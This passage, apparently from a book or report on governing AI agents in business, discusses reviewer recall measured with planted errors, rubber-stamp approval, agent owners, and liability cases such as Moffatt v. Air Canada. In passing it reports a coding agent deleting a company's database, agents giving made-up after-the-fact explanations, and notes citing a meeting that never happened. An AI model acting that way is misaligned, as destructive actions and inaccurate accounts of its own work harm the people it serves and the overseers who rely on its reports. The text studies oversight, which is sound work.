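Suppose random audits show that the 4,000 cases fall into two groups. In 2,400 of them the agent proposes an ordinary refund under the policy, and only 20 of these proposals are wrong. The other 1,600 involve disputed facts, exceptions or large sums, and 180 of these are wrong. The retailer can then compare its options:

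| What the clerks check | Hours a month | Errors caught out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 cases for six minutes | 400 | 160 |
| All 4,000 cases for two minutes | 133 | 83 |
| The 1,600 riskier cases for six minutes | 160 | 144 |

Checking only the riskier cases takes one full-time clerk and catches most of the errors that 2.5 clerks would catch by checking every case. Adding the 2,400 ordinary cases would cost another £3,600 a month and catch 16 more errors, worth about £640. The retailer should still check a random hundred of the ordinary cases each month, which takes ten hours, in case the agent gets worse.

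Many companies seem to do the opposite. PwC's *Human oversight*, based on research with the website CIO.com, finds that people often review routine, low-risk decisions, while decisions that need real judgement get limited or inconsistent scrutiny. PwC advises companies on such matters, so it has an interest in finding them badly organised, but the pattern is plausible because routine decisions are the easiest to queue and the quickest to approve.

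The retailer should sort cases by how often the agent has turned out to be wrong, not by the confidence it reports. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a rule under which an organisation adjusts how much it delegates as an AI's forecasts prove more or less accurate, but hardly at all when only the AI's reported confidence changes. This fits the lamp case, where the agent had no reason to doubt the wrong date.

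The clerk should decide some of the 1,600 cases without seeing the agent's answer, as Johnson suggests for random samples. When a customer writes about a death in the family, for example, a clerk who reads the agent's proposed refusal first may look only for reasons to agree. Deciding a case this way takes longer than six minutes, so the retailer should reserve it for the few hundred cases where a bad decision would hurt someone most.

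### Planting known errors

The 80% in these calculations was an assumption. The retailer can replace it with a measurement by giving reviewers work with known errors, as Wiles and her co-authors did.

Each month, the owner of the agent could slip 40 wrong proposals among the 1,600 riskier cases. The best source is old requests that the agent got wrong, with the names and dates changed. A clerk should be able to spot some of the mistakes from the agent's summary and others only by opening another record. The software has to recognise the planted cases and stop any decision about them from reaching a customer or moving money.

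If the clerks catch 28 of the 40 planted errors, their recall is 70%. If they also found 126 genuine errors that month, there were probably about 180 in total (126 ÷ 0.7), of which about 54 got through. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the retailer will underestimate how many got through and think its reviewers are better than they are.

Forty cases is also a small sample. The clerks caught 28, so their true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 83%, and the month's total anywhere from about 150 errors to 240. The retailer should combine several months of results before it draws conclusions about the desk, and even more before it compares individual clerks.

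It also needs to measure false alarms, because a clerk who rejected every proposal would catch all 40 planted errors. If she rejects 60 proposals and a second look shows that only 30 were wrong, her precision is 50%. In the experiment, precision was about 70%, so roughly three in ten of the managers' objections were mistaken. At a refund desk, a mistaken objection might mean denying a refund that the agent was right to approve.

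The clerks should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. They should also know what the results are for. If everyone's recall drops in the same month, the most likely cause is too many cases or a confusing screen, and disciplining individual clerks would only make them scapegoats. Clerks who fear discipline might also look for signs that a case is planted, such as an old order number, instead of reading the requests.

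### When another signature adds nothing

After a bad mistake, an organisation is often tempted to require a second approval. In theory, two reviewers who each independently catch 70% of errors will together catch 91% (1 − 0.3²).

But each reviewer may take less care because the other one exists. If each catches 45% of errors instead of 70%, together they catch about 70% (1 − 0.55²), the same as one careful reviewer, so the retailer gains nothing by paying for the second review.

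A rough estimate from Wiles and colleagues' figures suggests that extra review would have made up for only part of the loss from weaker checking, and would have taken more people's time. Nobody carried out the second reviews that the managers asked for, so the estimate assumes that second reviewers would have worked independently and been exactly as good as the first. In the organisations that list agents, managers who thought a tool had written the drafts caught 37% of the errors and half of them asked for another review, so about 49% of errors would have been caught in the end. Managers who thought an AI employee had written the drafts caught 30% and 72% of them asked for another review, which gives about 45%.

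According to the newer version of the paper, which Heil quotes, people still ask for another review because it "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone". A signature can therefore help the person who requests it even if it does nothing for the customer.

A second person, like a second model, will miss the same error if she has only the same information. Her approval also doesn't serve as a check if she has no practical way to refuse. Suppose the refunds manager signs off 400 approved exceptions every Friday from a list of names and sums. She might notice a refund of £4,000 that should have been £40, but she can't tell whether a customer's parcel arrived late, because the list has no delivery information.

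The retailer can use planted errors to test the manager's review directly. If the clerks miss 12 of the 40 each month and all 12 go on to the manager, she sees 36 in three months. If she catches none of them, the retailer should stop requiring her signature or change what she sees. She might do more good by reading ten complete cases each Friday, with the customers' messages and the courier's records, than by signing 400 lines.

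### Signs that approval has become automatic

Asking reviewers whether they are paying attention is not much use. In the experiment, managers' confidence in signing off did not differ significantly between the tool and the AI employee, even in the organisations where the AI employee's errors were more likely to get through. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes watching what people do instead, by recording how much of a task they hand over, what they check afterwards, and whether they take back control. Its findings are exploratory, but these records showed differences in oversight that people's ratings of their trust in the AI only partly captured.

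The refund desk's software could similarly log how long a clerk spends on each case, whether she opens the courier's record, and how often she changes the agent's proposal. Some cases are easy, so a fast approval is not suspicious in itself. It is more worrying if she spends the same 15 seconds on a disputed delivery as on the return of an unopened kettle, or stops opening the courier's record after her first month.

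The rate at which clerks overturn the agent is harder to interpret. If 180 of 1,600 proposals are wrong and clerks catch 70% of those, they should overturn about 126, or 8% of all proposals. If the rate drops to 1%, the agent may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped reading. The organisation can check which by planting errors among the proposals. A clerk who still catches 70% of errors has only a 0.2% chance of missing five planted ones in a row (0.3⁵), so one who misses all five has almost certainly stopped checking properly.

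The retailer should look at her workload first. If she has 200 cases a day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, and training can't raise that to six. If she has enough time, it may help to tell her in advance that a colleague will ask her to explain a few randomly chosen approvals, since people think more carefully when they expect to justify a decision to somebody whose opinion they don't know. Moving her to customer calls for part of each day would also give her a break from a task in which the answer is nearly always yes.

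If the clerk still misses the planted errors after these measures, the approval step isn't protecting anyone. The retailer would do better to remove it, lower the agent's limits for those cases, and use her time for random audits and the requests she decides herself.

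## Naming a person who can answer for the agent

If the retailer removes an approval step that protects nobody, the refund agent will decide more requests alone, and somebody still has to answer for those decisions. The usual advice is to give every agent a named owner who answers for what it does. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper for small and medium-sized companies, recommends a one-page charter for each agent that names its owner. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* reports that speakers at an MIT symposium for chief information officers also called for clear ownership of agents' decisions.

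The retailer's register already lists Helen Marsh, the refunds manager, as the owner of its agent. But a company can name an owner without giving that person any control over the agent. SmarterArticles' blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that naming an owner may just move the blame from the companies that build and deploy an agent to the nearest employee, who signed off on a system she did not design and had little power to stop.

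### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can end up protecting those systems in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had limited control.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, so more water drained away. The backup supply did not help, because somebody had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water and had to infer the amount from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that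 there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the reactor's core melted.

Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that this account leaves out people who had more control over the conditions in which the operators worked. The designers had not given the operators a proper gauge. The managers had known about the troublesome pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the regulators had neglected valve maintenance.

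Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate a concept and quoted headlines without counting them, so her article can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. But Marsh could be blamed unfairly too if the vendor updated the model without telling her, the agent refused hundreds of bereaved customers the next day, and a journalist asked who was in charge of refunds.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

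Something similar happens in ordinary workplaces, even when there has been no accident. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in what the researchers call management, which ranged from a restaurant chain's crew members to a recruiting director. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers compared who made each decision, who could challenge it and who had to explain it.

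They found AI in three roles. In healthcare it was an assistant that suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies on a scan, while the doctor decided. In finance it was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and a member of staff told the customer. In the third group it was a manager whose schedules and recommendations became the default. The recruiting director said that once the AI had made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

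The mismatch was clearest among the finance workers. One banker said of rejected customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer had two clients in very similar situations, one referred by the other. The system approved only one of them, and all he could do was apologise. Two participants described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical problem or a natural disaster. Both participants thought the system had missed something important, but it gave them little opportunity to add it. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry: the worker must still answer for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved to the AI.

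Both people who described the bankruptcies were branch managers, so a company can't assume that a senior-sounding title gives an owner control.

The study is small, and each role occurred mainly in one kind of work, so some of the complaints may reflect banking work rather than the arbiter role. The researchers interviewed neither the customers nor the executives who introduced the systems. Most of the systems only scored, flagged or scheduled things. An agent that writes to customers directly could leave the worker worse off, because she may first hear of a refusal when somebody calls to complain.

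A longer study followed how people cope in this position. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, compared loan consultants at a large German bank, seed sorters at a plant-breeding company, and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. In each place, an AI tool had taken over a decision that these experts used to make. They could not easily overrule it but still had to present its decisions to clients. The researchers observed the work for about 31 days at the bank, 170 at the plant breeder and 180 among the recruiters, and interviewed experts and clients in all three. They distinguish four ways of presenting the AI's decisions:

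| Practice | What the experts did | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hid the AI's output and gave reasons of their own | Loan consultants throughout, seed sorters at first |
| Showcasing | Presented the AI's scores as objective evidence | Recruiters at first |
| Enhancing | Studied the AI's output and added their own knowledge to it | Seed sorters later |
| Calibrating | Had developers redesign the output so that it needed less explanation | Recruiters later |

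Mayer and colleagues attribute the pattern to two features of the experts' relationship with their clients. Bank customers and supply chain managers respected the experts' knowledge, so the consultants and sorters saw the AI as a threat and hid it. The senior managers who interviewed job candidates thought they knew better than the recruiters, so the recruiters welcomed scores that were harder to dismiss.

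The other feature is whether the experts saw the same clients again. Supply chain managers complained that "colour" was too vague a reason for rejecting seed, because they needed to decide which country to send each batch to. So the sorters learned which patterns in the AI's images might mean that some plants would come up late. Loan customers seldom returned. If an explanation made no sense, they could try another bank, so the consultants learned nothing from it.

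The consultants' masking is particularly worrying for accountability. When they could not make sense of a refusal, some made up a plausible reason, such as a new income threshold, which one consultant called "quite convenient". In a meeting the researchers observed, a consultant blamed the customer's credit history. When the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about. A customer who believes an invented reason can't challenge the real one, and he may waste weeks trying to correct an accurate credit record.

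Mayer and colleagues mainly examine whether clients accepted the experts' authority, not whether the explanations were true or the decisions good. For example, the plant breeder sometimes used the sorters' explanations to reject buyers' complaints. All three cases involved prediction tools rather than language models. A language model can write a convincing reason for almost any refusal, so masking may become easier. An owner should therefore have access to the agent's actual records and hear regularly from the people it affects.

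### Naming one person or holding the whole system responsible

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked 29 experts whether they agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 72% (21 people) agreed or strongly agreed. Five disagreed and three were neutral. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company Instalily.ai, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a "governance fiction" that helps companies hide who is to blame.

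Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed, saying that governance does not necessarily fail when agents are treated as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would avoid treating them this way for high-stakes decisions but thought "it may be just fine" for others. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the wording. The retailer can treat its agent as autonomous in the sense that it decides £40 refunds alone, while Marsh remains accountable for the results. The organisers chose the panel, so the 72% describes only these experts.

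BCG reports that 69% of executives in a separate survey by the same two organisations agreed that "holding agentic AI accountable" requires new management approaches. That wording implies a company can hold an agent accountable, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's majority view.

The article about the panel recommends naming a human who is accountable for every decision and governing the system instead of the agent, so that its developers, the company that deploys it and the people who set its scope share responsibility. SmarterArticles points out that these recommendations are in tension, and that a company will find it much easier to name a person than to organise shared responsibility.

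They are compatible if the owner's job is to explain what happened and get it corrected, without taking the blame for others' mistakes. Marsh can tell a customer that an update changed how the agent read the returns policy, reverse the refusal and apologise. The vendor still has to answer to the retailer for the update. This works only if the retailer has recorded who chose the vendor, who may change the agent's instructions and who maintains the delivery data. Otherwise anyone who investigates will look no further than Marsh.

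Dividing work among several agents makes it harder to keep track of these duties. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 paper in the journal *Digital Society* that calls the problem a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of a workflow. Lecture slides from the Hasso Plattner Institute (2026) summarise a similar idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that the user, operator and developer each have some responsibility, but nobody has enough of it for any consequences to follow.

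Suppose the retailer replaces its refund agent with four agents, each with its own owner. One reads the customer's message, another looks up the order, another applies the policy, and the last writes the reply. If each makes a mistake in 1% of cases, independently of the others, and any mistake spoils the result, the share of customers who get a wrong answer is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

Almost 800 of the 20,000 monthly requests are handled wrongly, yet each owner can truthfully report that her agent is 99% accurate and made only 200 mistakes.

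The problem with the slow parcel would be even harder to catch. The look-up agent correctly reports the day the lamp left the warehouse, and the policy agent correctly works out that 38 days is more than 30. So none of the four owners has a mistake to explain, even though the customer has wrongly lost her refund.

These accounts are conceptual, and each person's responsibility does not have to shrink when more people share it. If two people could each have checked the delivery date and neither did, they can both be fully at fault. The practical remedy is for one person to be responsible for the result the customer receives. The people responsible for the four steps then answer to her, and she counts mistakes by what happened to customers.

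### Testing whether the owner has control

London Business School's *Who’s in charge?* advises organisations to give the people who oversee AI the time, authority and understanding to stop it. An owner also needs a budget, because stopping an agent costs money, and protection, because it can make her unpopular. The retailer can test all of this before anything goes wrong:

| What the owner needs | A test |
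|---|---|
| Information | Pick ten of last month's decisions at random and ask her to explain them within a day |
| Time | Add up the hours that the work takes and compare them with her diary |
| Authority | Ask her on a Friday afternoon to pause a harmless part of the agent's work, and time how long it takes |
| Budget | Ask whose permission she needs to run the desk without the agent for a week |
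| Protection | Find out what happened to the last person who stopped something that turned out to be working properly |

The owner's explanations of the ten decisions have to match the agent's logs. If they only had to sound plausible, the German loan consultants might have passed. Authority also does not make up for missing information. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, could presumably have stopped its coding agent at any time, but he did not know that a token in one of the company's files could delete the database.

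In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) thinks that people can keep track of only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". He gives no data for this, and the number must depend on what the agents do. If an owner needs four hours a week per agent to read a sample of decisions, follow up complaints and check changes, ten agents fill a 40-hour week, and a manager who can spare one eight-hour day a week can own two.

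The owner needs the authority to change the agent as well as to stop it. If she can only stop it, she may put up with a fault she would otherwise correct, because stopping the agent would leave 1,000 customers a day waiting for an answer. She should be able to lower the refund limit, send one kind of request to clerks, or withdraw an instruction. Anandarajan, of Drexel University, writes that when authority is unclear, oversight becomes informal and inconsistent, and people act as a safety valve rather than as accountable decision-makers.

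The budget has to cover the work the agent would have done. If the owner stopped the refund desk's agent from making decisions, clerks would need 50 hours a day to check and send its drafts. At £15 an hour, that would cost £750 a day, or £3,750 for a five-day week. An owner who needs the finance director's signature to spend that much may well wait over a weekend, hoping the problem goes away.

Protection is the hardest condition to test, because the company doesn't have to act on its promise until somebody relies on it. In the Robodebt scheme, Taylor took her concerns as far as the head of the department, and averaging continued for more than two years afterwards. The retailer can state in writing that an owner who stops an agent in good faith will not miss her targets because of it, even if the alarm was false. It should also make sure her bonus doesn't depend on the agent's savings, and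 give her somebody outside her management line to complain to. If the owners of 40 agents have not stopped any of them in a year, the agents may all have worked well, but it is worth asking the owners privately whether they felt able to stop one.

If an owner fails one of these tests, the company can either give her what she lacks or replace her in the register with somebody who already has it.

### Named managers in British finance

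In Britain, the Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. A firm needs a regulator's approval for each of its most senior managers, and has to write a statement of what each one is responsible for. Larger firms also draw up a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that they can see whether anything important is nobody's responsibility.

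If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if it shows that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament first passed a law that would have made managers prove they had taken such steps, but replaced it before it took effect.

In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform that a sister company had built and was to run, and many of them then had trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, Abarca was senior enough to have demanded better evidence that the supplier was ready. The case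 suggests that a manager who buys an agent can't answer for it by repeating the vendor's assurances.

The regime has no separate post for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2024 that the existing rules cover it, because a senior manager responsible for part of the business is also responsible for the AI used there. Technology usually comes under the chief operations officer, so an AI agent used in lending could involve both that officer and the manager responsible for lending. The firm has to settle which of them answers for what.

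It is less clear which steps are reasonable when nobody can fully predict what an agent will do. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could harm consumers. The committee evidently thought firms did not have a clear enough answer.

The regime deals with two of the dangers in naming an owner. It names a manager near the top of the firm, where the power usually is, and judges her by what she did rather than by the outcome. But managers who know a regulator will examine their steps have a reason to collect paperwork, a weakness that Tetlock and his co-authors found in other systems that judge people on process. The regime also does little to help the loan officer explain a refusal to the applicant.

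A company outside finance can copy the written statements and the map. It has no regulator to enforce them, so its board or auditors would have to check that the managers really have the powers described.

### Repairing an owner's role

Such a check might find several problems at the manufacturer whose invoice agent withheld a small supplier's payment. Suppose the company had named its accounts manager as the agent's owner. The agent handles 3,000 invoices a month and withholds payment on 60 of them as suspected duplicates. The manager has two hours a week for this work. She can see that the agent has withheld a payment but not which invoices it compared. Only the IT department can release the money, which takes three working days. Part of her bonus depends on the agent processing 98% of invoices without human involvement.

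When the supplier calls on Friday morning, the manager can say only that the agent flagged the invoice as a duplicate. She asks IT to release the payment, which will now arrive on Wednesday at the earliest. She would like to switch off the duplicate check for repeat orders, but the finance director has to approve that and is on a flight. She passes only one of the five tests, because she has the budget to hire a temporary clerk.

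The cheapest fix is to give information to the person who answers for the agent. The IT department can build a screen that shows the two suspected duplicate invoices side by side, with their purchase orders and delivery notes. The company can then give her the right to release any withheld payment up to £10,000 and to suspend the duplicate check for one supplier or all suppliers.

The finance director will worry about paying invoices twice, so the company should work out what suspending the check could cost. If half of the 60 withheld invoices are real duplicates and they average £1,500, suspending it for all suppliers would put about £10,000 a week at risk. The company could probably recover most of that from suppliers it deals with regularly. Suspending the check only for suppliers that often repeat an order would cost much less.

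Spending ten minutes on each of the 60 invoices withheld each month takes ten hours, more than her two hours a week allow. The company doubles her time to four hours a week so that she can also follow up complaints and check changes to the agent. It replaces the 98% target in her bonus with one for paying suppliers correctly and on time. It also records that IT must answer her questions about purchase order data within a day, that the vendor must warn her before it updates the model, and that the finance director answers for the decision to buy the agent and let it withhold payments.

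If the supplier called after these changes, the manager could open the record during the call, see that the two invoices belong to different purchase orders, and release the money that morning. She could then suspend the check for repeat orders and look through the month's other withheld invoices for the same mistake. If the finance director still thinks an accounts manager should not have the right to suspend the check, the company should name him as the owner and put the supplier's call through to him.

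## Explaining, repairing and paying for a harmful decision

With the right screen and permissions, the accounts manager can fix most of the supplier's problem in one phone call. Some mistakes take much longer to repair. Suppose the retailer sells a £60 water filter that screws onto the pipe under a kitchen sink. A customer asks to return hers, and the refund agent tells her to unscrew it and post it back, without telling her to close the valve first. The water does £6,000 of damage to her kitchen.

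### From the first call to a changed system

After the customer calls, Helen Marsh, the agent's owner, has to stop the agent from causing another flood. She can do this without closing the refund desk by having software hold every message about removing a fitted product until a clerk has read it. Somebody should also copy the agent's instructions and logs before anyone edits them, because an engineer who corrects the instructions straight away may overwrite the only copy of the version that caused the flood.

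Marsh then has to find the other customers who received the same advice. A search of the agent's messages shows that it told 84 customers to remove a filter this month and left out the warning for 52 of them. Clerks phone all 52 that afternoon. Thirty have not touched the filter yet. Two have water damage but never complained, because they thought it was their own fault.

Finding the cause takes longer. Two things had changed that month: the vendor had updated the model, and a manager had told the agent to keep its replies under 50 words. An engineer runs the customer's request 100 times with each combination and counts the replies that leave out the valve:

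| | Earlier instructions | "Keep replies under 50 words" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0 | 3 |
| Updated model | 2 | 62 |

Neither change would have done much harm alone. The retailer can learn this only if it recorded which versions were running and the vendor still offers the earlier model.

Marsh could also ask the agent why it left out the warning. It would probably give a fluent answer, as the coding agent did after deleting PocketOS's database. But a language model usually answers such a question by reading the conversation and composing a likely explanation. Another copy of the model that had never dealt with the customer could write a similar one. The agent might mention the word limit, which is in its instructions, but it is very unlikely to mention the update, because it doesn't know how the earlier model behaved. The engineer can use its answer as a guess to test. Notes that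 the agent made before it sent the message are somewhat better evidence, because nobody had complained yet. But such notes can also be wrong, and those of Anthropic's shopkeeping agent included a meeting that never happened.

The retailer needs to tell the customer briefly that its software left out a step, that the mistake was not hers, and that the retailer will pay for the repairs. In England and Wales, an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence, though managers often fear that it will count against them in court. If the agent had refused a customer a refund, she would also need to know the facts and the rule that decided her case. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, wants explanations that enable people to challenge a decision.

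Compensation should put the customer in the position she would have been in if the message had been correct. That means paying for the floor, the plumber and perhaps two nights in a hotel. The two customers who blamed themselves should be compensated on the same basis.

The engineer must also change the system. The safer change is to have software insert the manufacturer's instructions word for word whenever a customer returns a fitted product. Removing the word limit and getting 100 good replies would not be enough, because an agent that still left out the warning in 2% of replies would have about a 13% chance of passing that test (0.98¹⁰⁰).

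None of this works unless the retailer has been keeping the right records since before the accident:

| Step | Records it needs |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The owner and deputy, and every login the agent holds |
| Find similar cases | All messages and actions in searchable form, with contact details |
| Reconstruct the cause | Versions of the model and instructions, the data the agent read, and who approved what |
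| Explain | The rule that applied and the reason for it |
| Repair and compensate | What the agent told each customer, and what each one lost |
| Change the system | Past cases to test the correction on |

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often produce an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. It recommends that they be able to show who the reviewer was, what should have made her intervene, whom she could turn to, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

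### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known early ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on the airline's website. Its chatbot advised that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the same message linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after travel.

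Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for a partial refund within a week, and emailed the airline through the winter. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. But the airline would not refund the difference in fare, and Moffatt did not accept the $200 coupon it offered. Air Canada proposed to correct the chatbot without refunding the customer, whereas in Robodebt the department corrected individual debts without changing the rule.

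To succeed in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement had caused a loss. Air Canada replied that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" description was his, although many accounts attribute it to the airline. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

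Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. He set out every fare and tax, so anyone can check his calculations. They contain two C$10 errors, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been C$670.88. A company that shows its calculations as clearly gives its customers the same chance to catch a mistake.

The case is a modest precedent. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced. The chatbot only supplied information, so it was not an AI agent. Still, a company that is responsible for what its software tells customers will struggle to deny responsibility for what the software does to them. Rivers also found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care, but he did not describe what reasonable care would have involved. Although the standard he applied was nominally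 carelessness, an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might also have lost.

### Fault-based, vicarious and strict liability

How much the retailer's care matters depends on the type of liability. Under fault-based liability, the retailer pays for the flooded kitchen only if it was careless, for example because it let the vendor's update go live without testing it. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit at work, however careful the employer was. Software isn't an employee and can't commit a legal wrong, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover it, perhaps by considering whether a clerk who sent the same message would have been careless. Strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness, and lawmakers can impose it on the deployer for harm its agent causes, or on the maker of a defective product.

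Details vary between countries, but in simplified form these are the parties who would bear the £6,000:

| Type of liability | The retailer did not test the update | The retailer tested it well but missed the fault | The filter's manual omitted the valve, so any clerk would have too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based | Retailer | Customer | Customer |
| Vicarious, extended to agents | Retailer | Retailer | Customer |
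| Strict, on the deployer | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
| Strict, on the maker of defective software | Vendor | Vendor | Customer |

If the manual was wrong, the customer could also claim from the filter's maker. The choice of liability rule matters most when the retailer was careful and the flood happened anyway, because fault-based liability then leaves the customer to pay for damage from a risk that the retailer chose to take and profited from.

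California still bases liability on fault, but its law AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, rules out one defence. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or somebody else's fault. A Californian retailer therefore could not blame the agent for the flood, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen how the update would behave, and that unforeseeability is the more serious half of the responsibility gap. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar rule in Connecticut, where employers have been barred since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against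 discrimination claims.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology makes it too hard to prove.

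If the customer lived in Ireland, she might use these rules to claim compensation for her kitchen from the agent's vendor. The vendor could reply that the Directive does not treat information as a product, and that a badly written message is only information. It isn't yet clear how courts will decide. The Directive also excludes purely financial losses, so it would not help a widower whom the agent wrongly refused a refund.

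### *Mobley v. Workday* and the supplier's liability

The most closely watched American case concerns whether a system's supplier can be liable alongside the organisation that uses it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

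American law against job discrimination defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. An agent in this legal sense is somebody who acts on another's behalf, so the dispute is about whether Workday, the company, is an agent, not whether its software is an AI agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally. She allowed claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether intended or not. *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (Akin Gump, 2026) explains that she did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found that it could plausibly be the employers' agent, since they had delegated to it some of the work of rejecting and advancing applicants.

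The difficulty with this theory is that an agent in law normally acts under the control of the person it serves, but employers can't inspect Workday's scoring rules or watch them operate. Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the Stanford Law Review, replies that a right to control is enough even if nobody uses it. Employers can switch features off, reconfigure them, audit the results, overrule individual recommendations or end the contract. Chang would hold liable a vendor that scores applicants, but not one that only stores their details. The argument is persuasive about the power to overrule, but the power to end a contract is much weaker evidence of control, because customers have it over almost every contractor.

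In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, so that other applicants could join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law because Workday's headquarters in the state gave them a sufficient basis, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

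More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up this group and to refuse permission for wider class actions. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet ruled that the software discriminated or that Workday is liable as an agent.

Workday's filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show how much a claim over AI hiring depends on records. To belong to the group bringing the claim, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features, and Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the great majority. Applicants can hardly know which features an employer had turned on. Workday adds that the plaintiffs reported the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of these features and from nearly 500 that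 had not. This is weak evidence for Workday, because most people who join such a lawsuit have been rejected, whatever the software did. The plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data Workday supplied did not include it.

Workday maintains that the employers made every decision. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, compares this with Air Canada's defence, which attributed the decision to the airline's software. In her view, both companies are avoiding accountability. Human approval can be a formality, as she argues, but Workday's account could still be true of some employers. Logs of how recruiters handled the software's recommendations would help a court identify those employers.

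### Tracing fault through several agents

The engineer's test in the water filter case shows why it is hard to divide blame between a vendor and a deployer. Removing either the vendor's update or the retailer's word limit would almost certainly have prevented the flood, and repeating the test cannot establish what percentage of the blame belongs to each.

Finding the cause takes many more test runs as the number of agents grows. If four agents handled each request and all four had changed that month, the engineer would have 16 combinations of old and new versions to test. At 100 runs per combination, that is 1,600 runs. With ten agents, there would be 1,024 combinations and over 100,000 runs. If another company owned one of the agents, she might not be able to run it at all.

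Burgess (2026) proposes a rule for such chains in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from the principle that nobody can make a promise on behalf of anyone else, so whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. A program that acts on a model's answer is responsible for acting on it, and the owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent. This rule is a sensible default when tracing fails. It makes the retailer responsible for the flood, because the retailer accepted the vendor's update and sent the resulting message.

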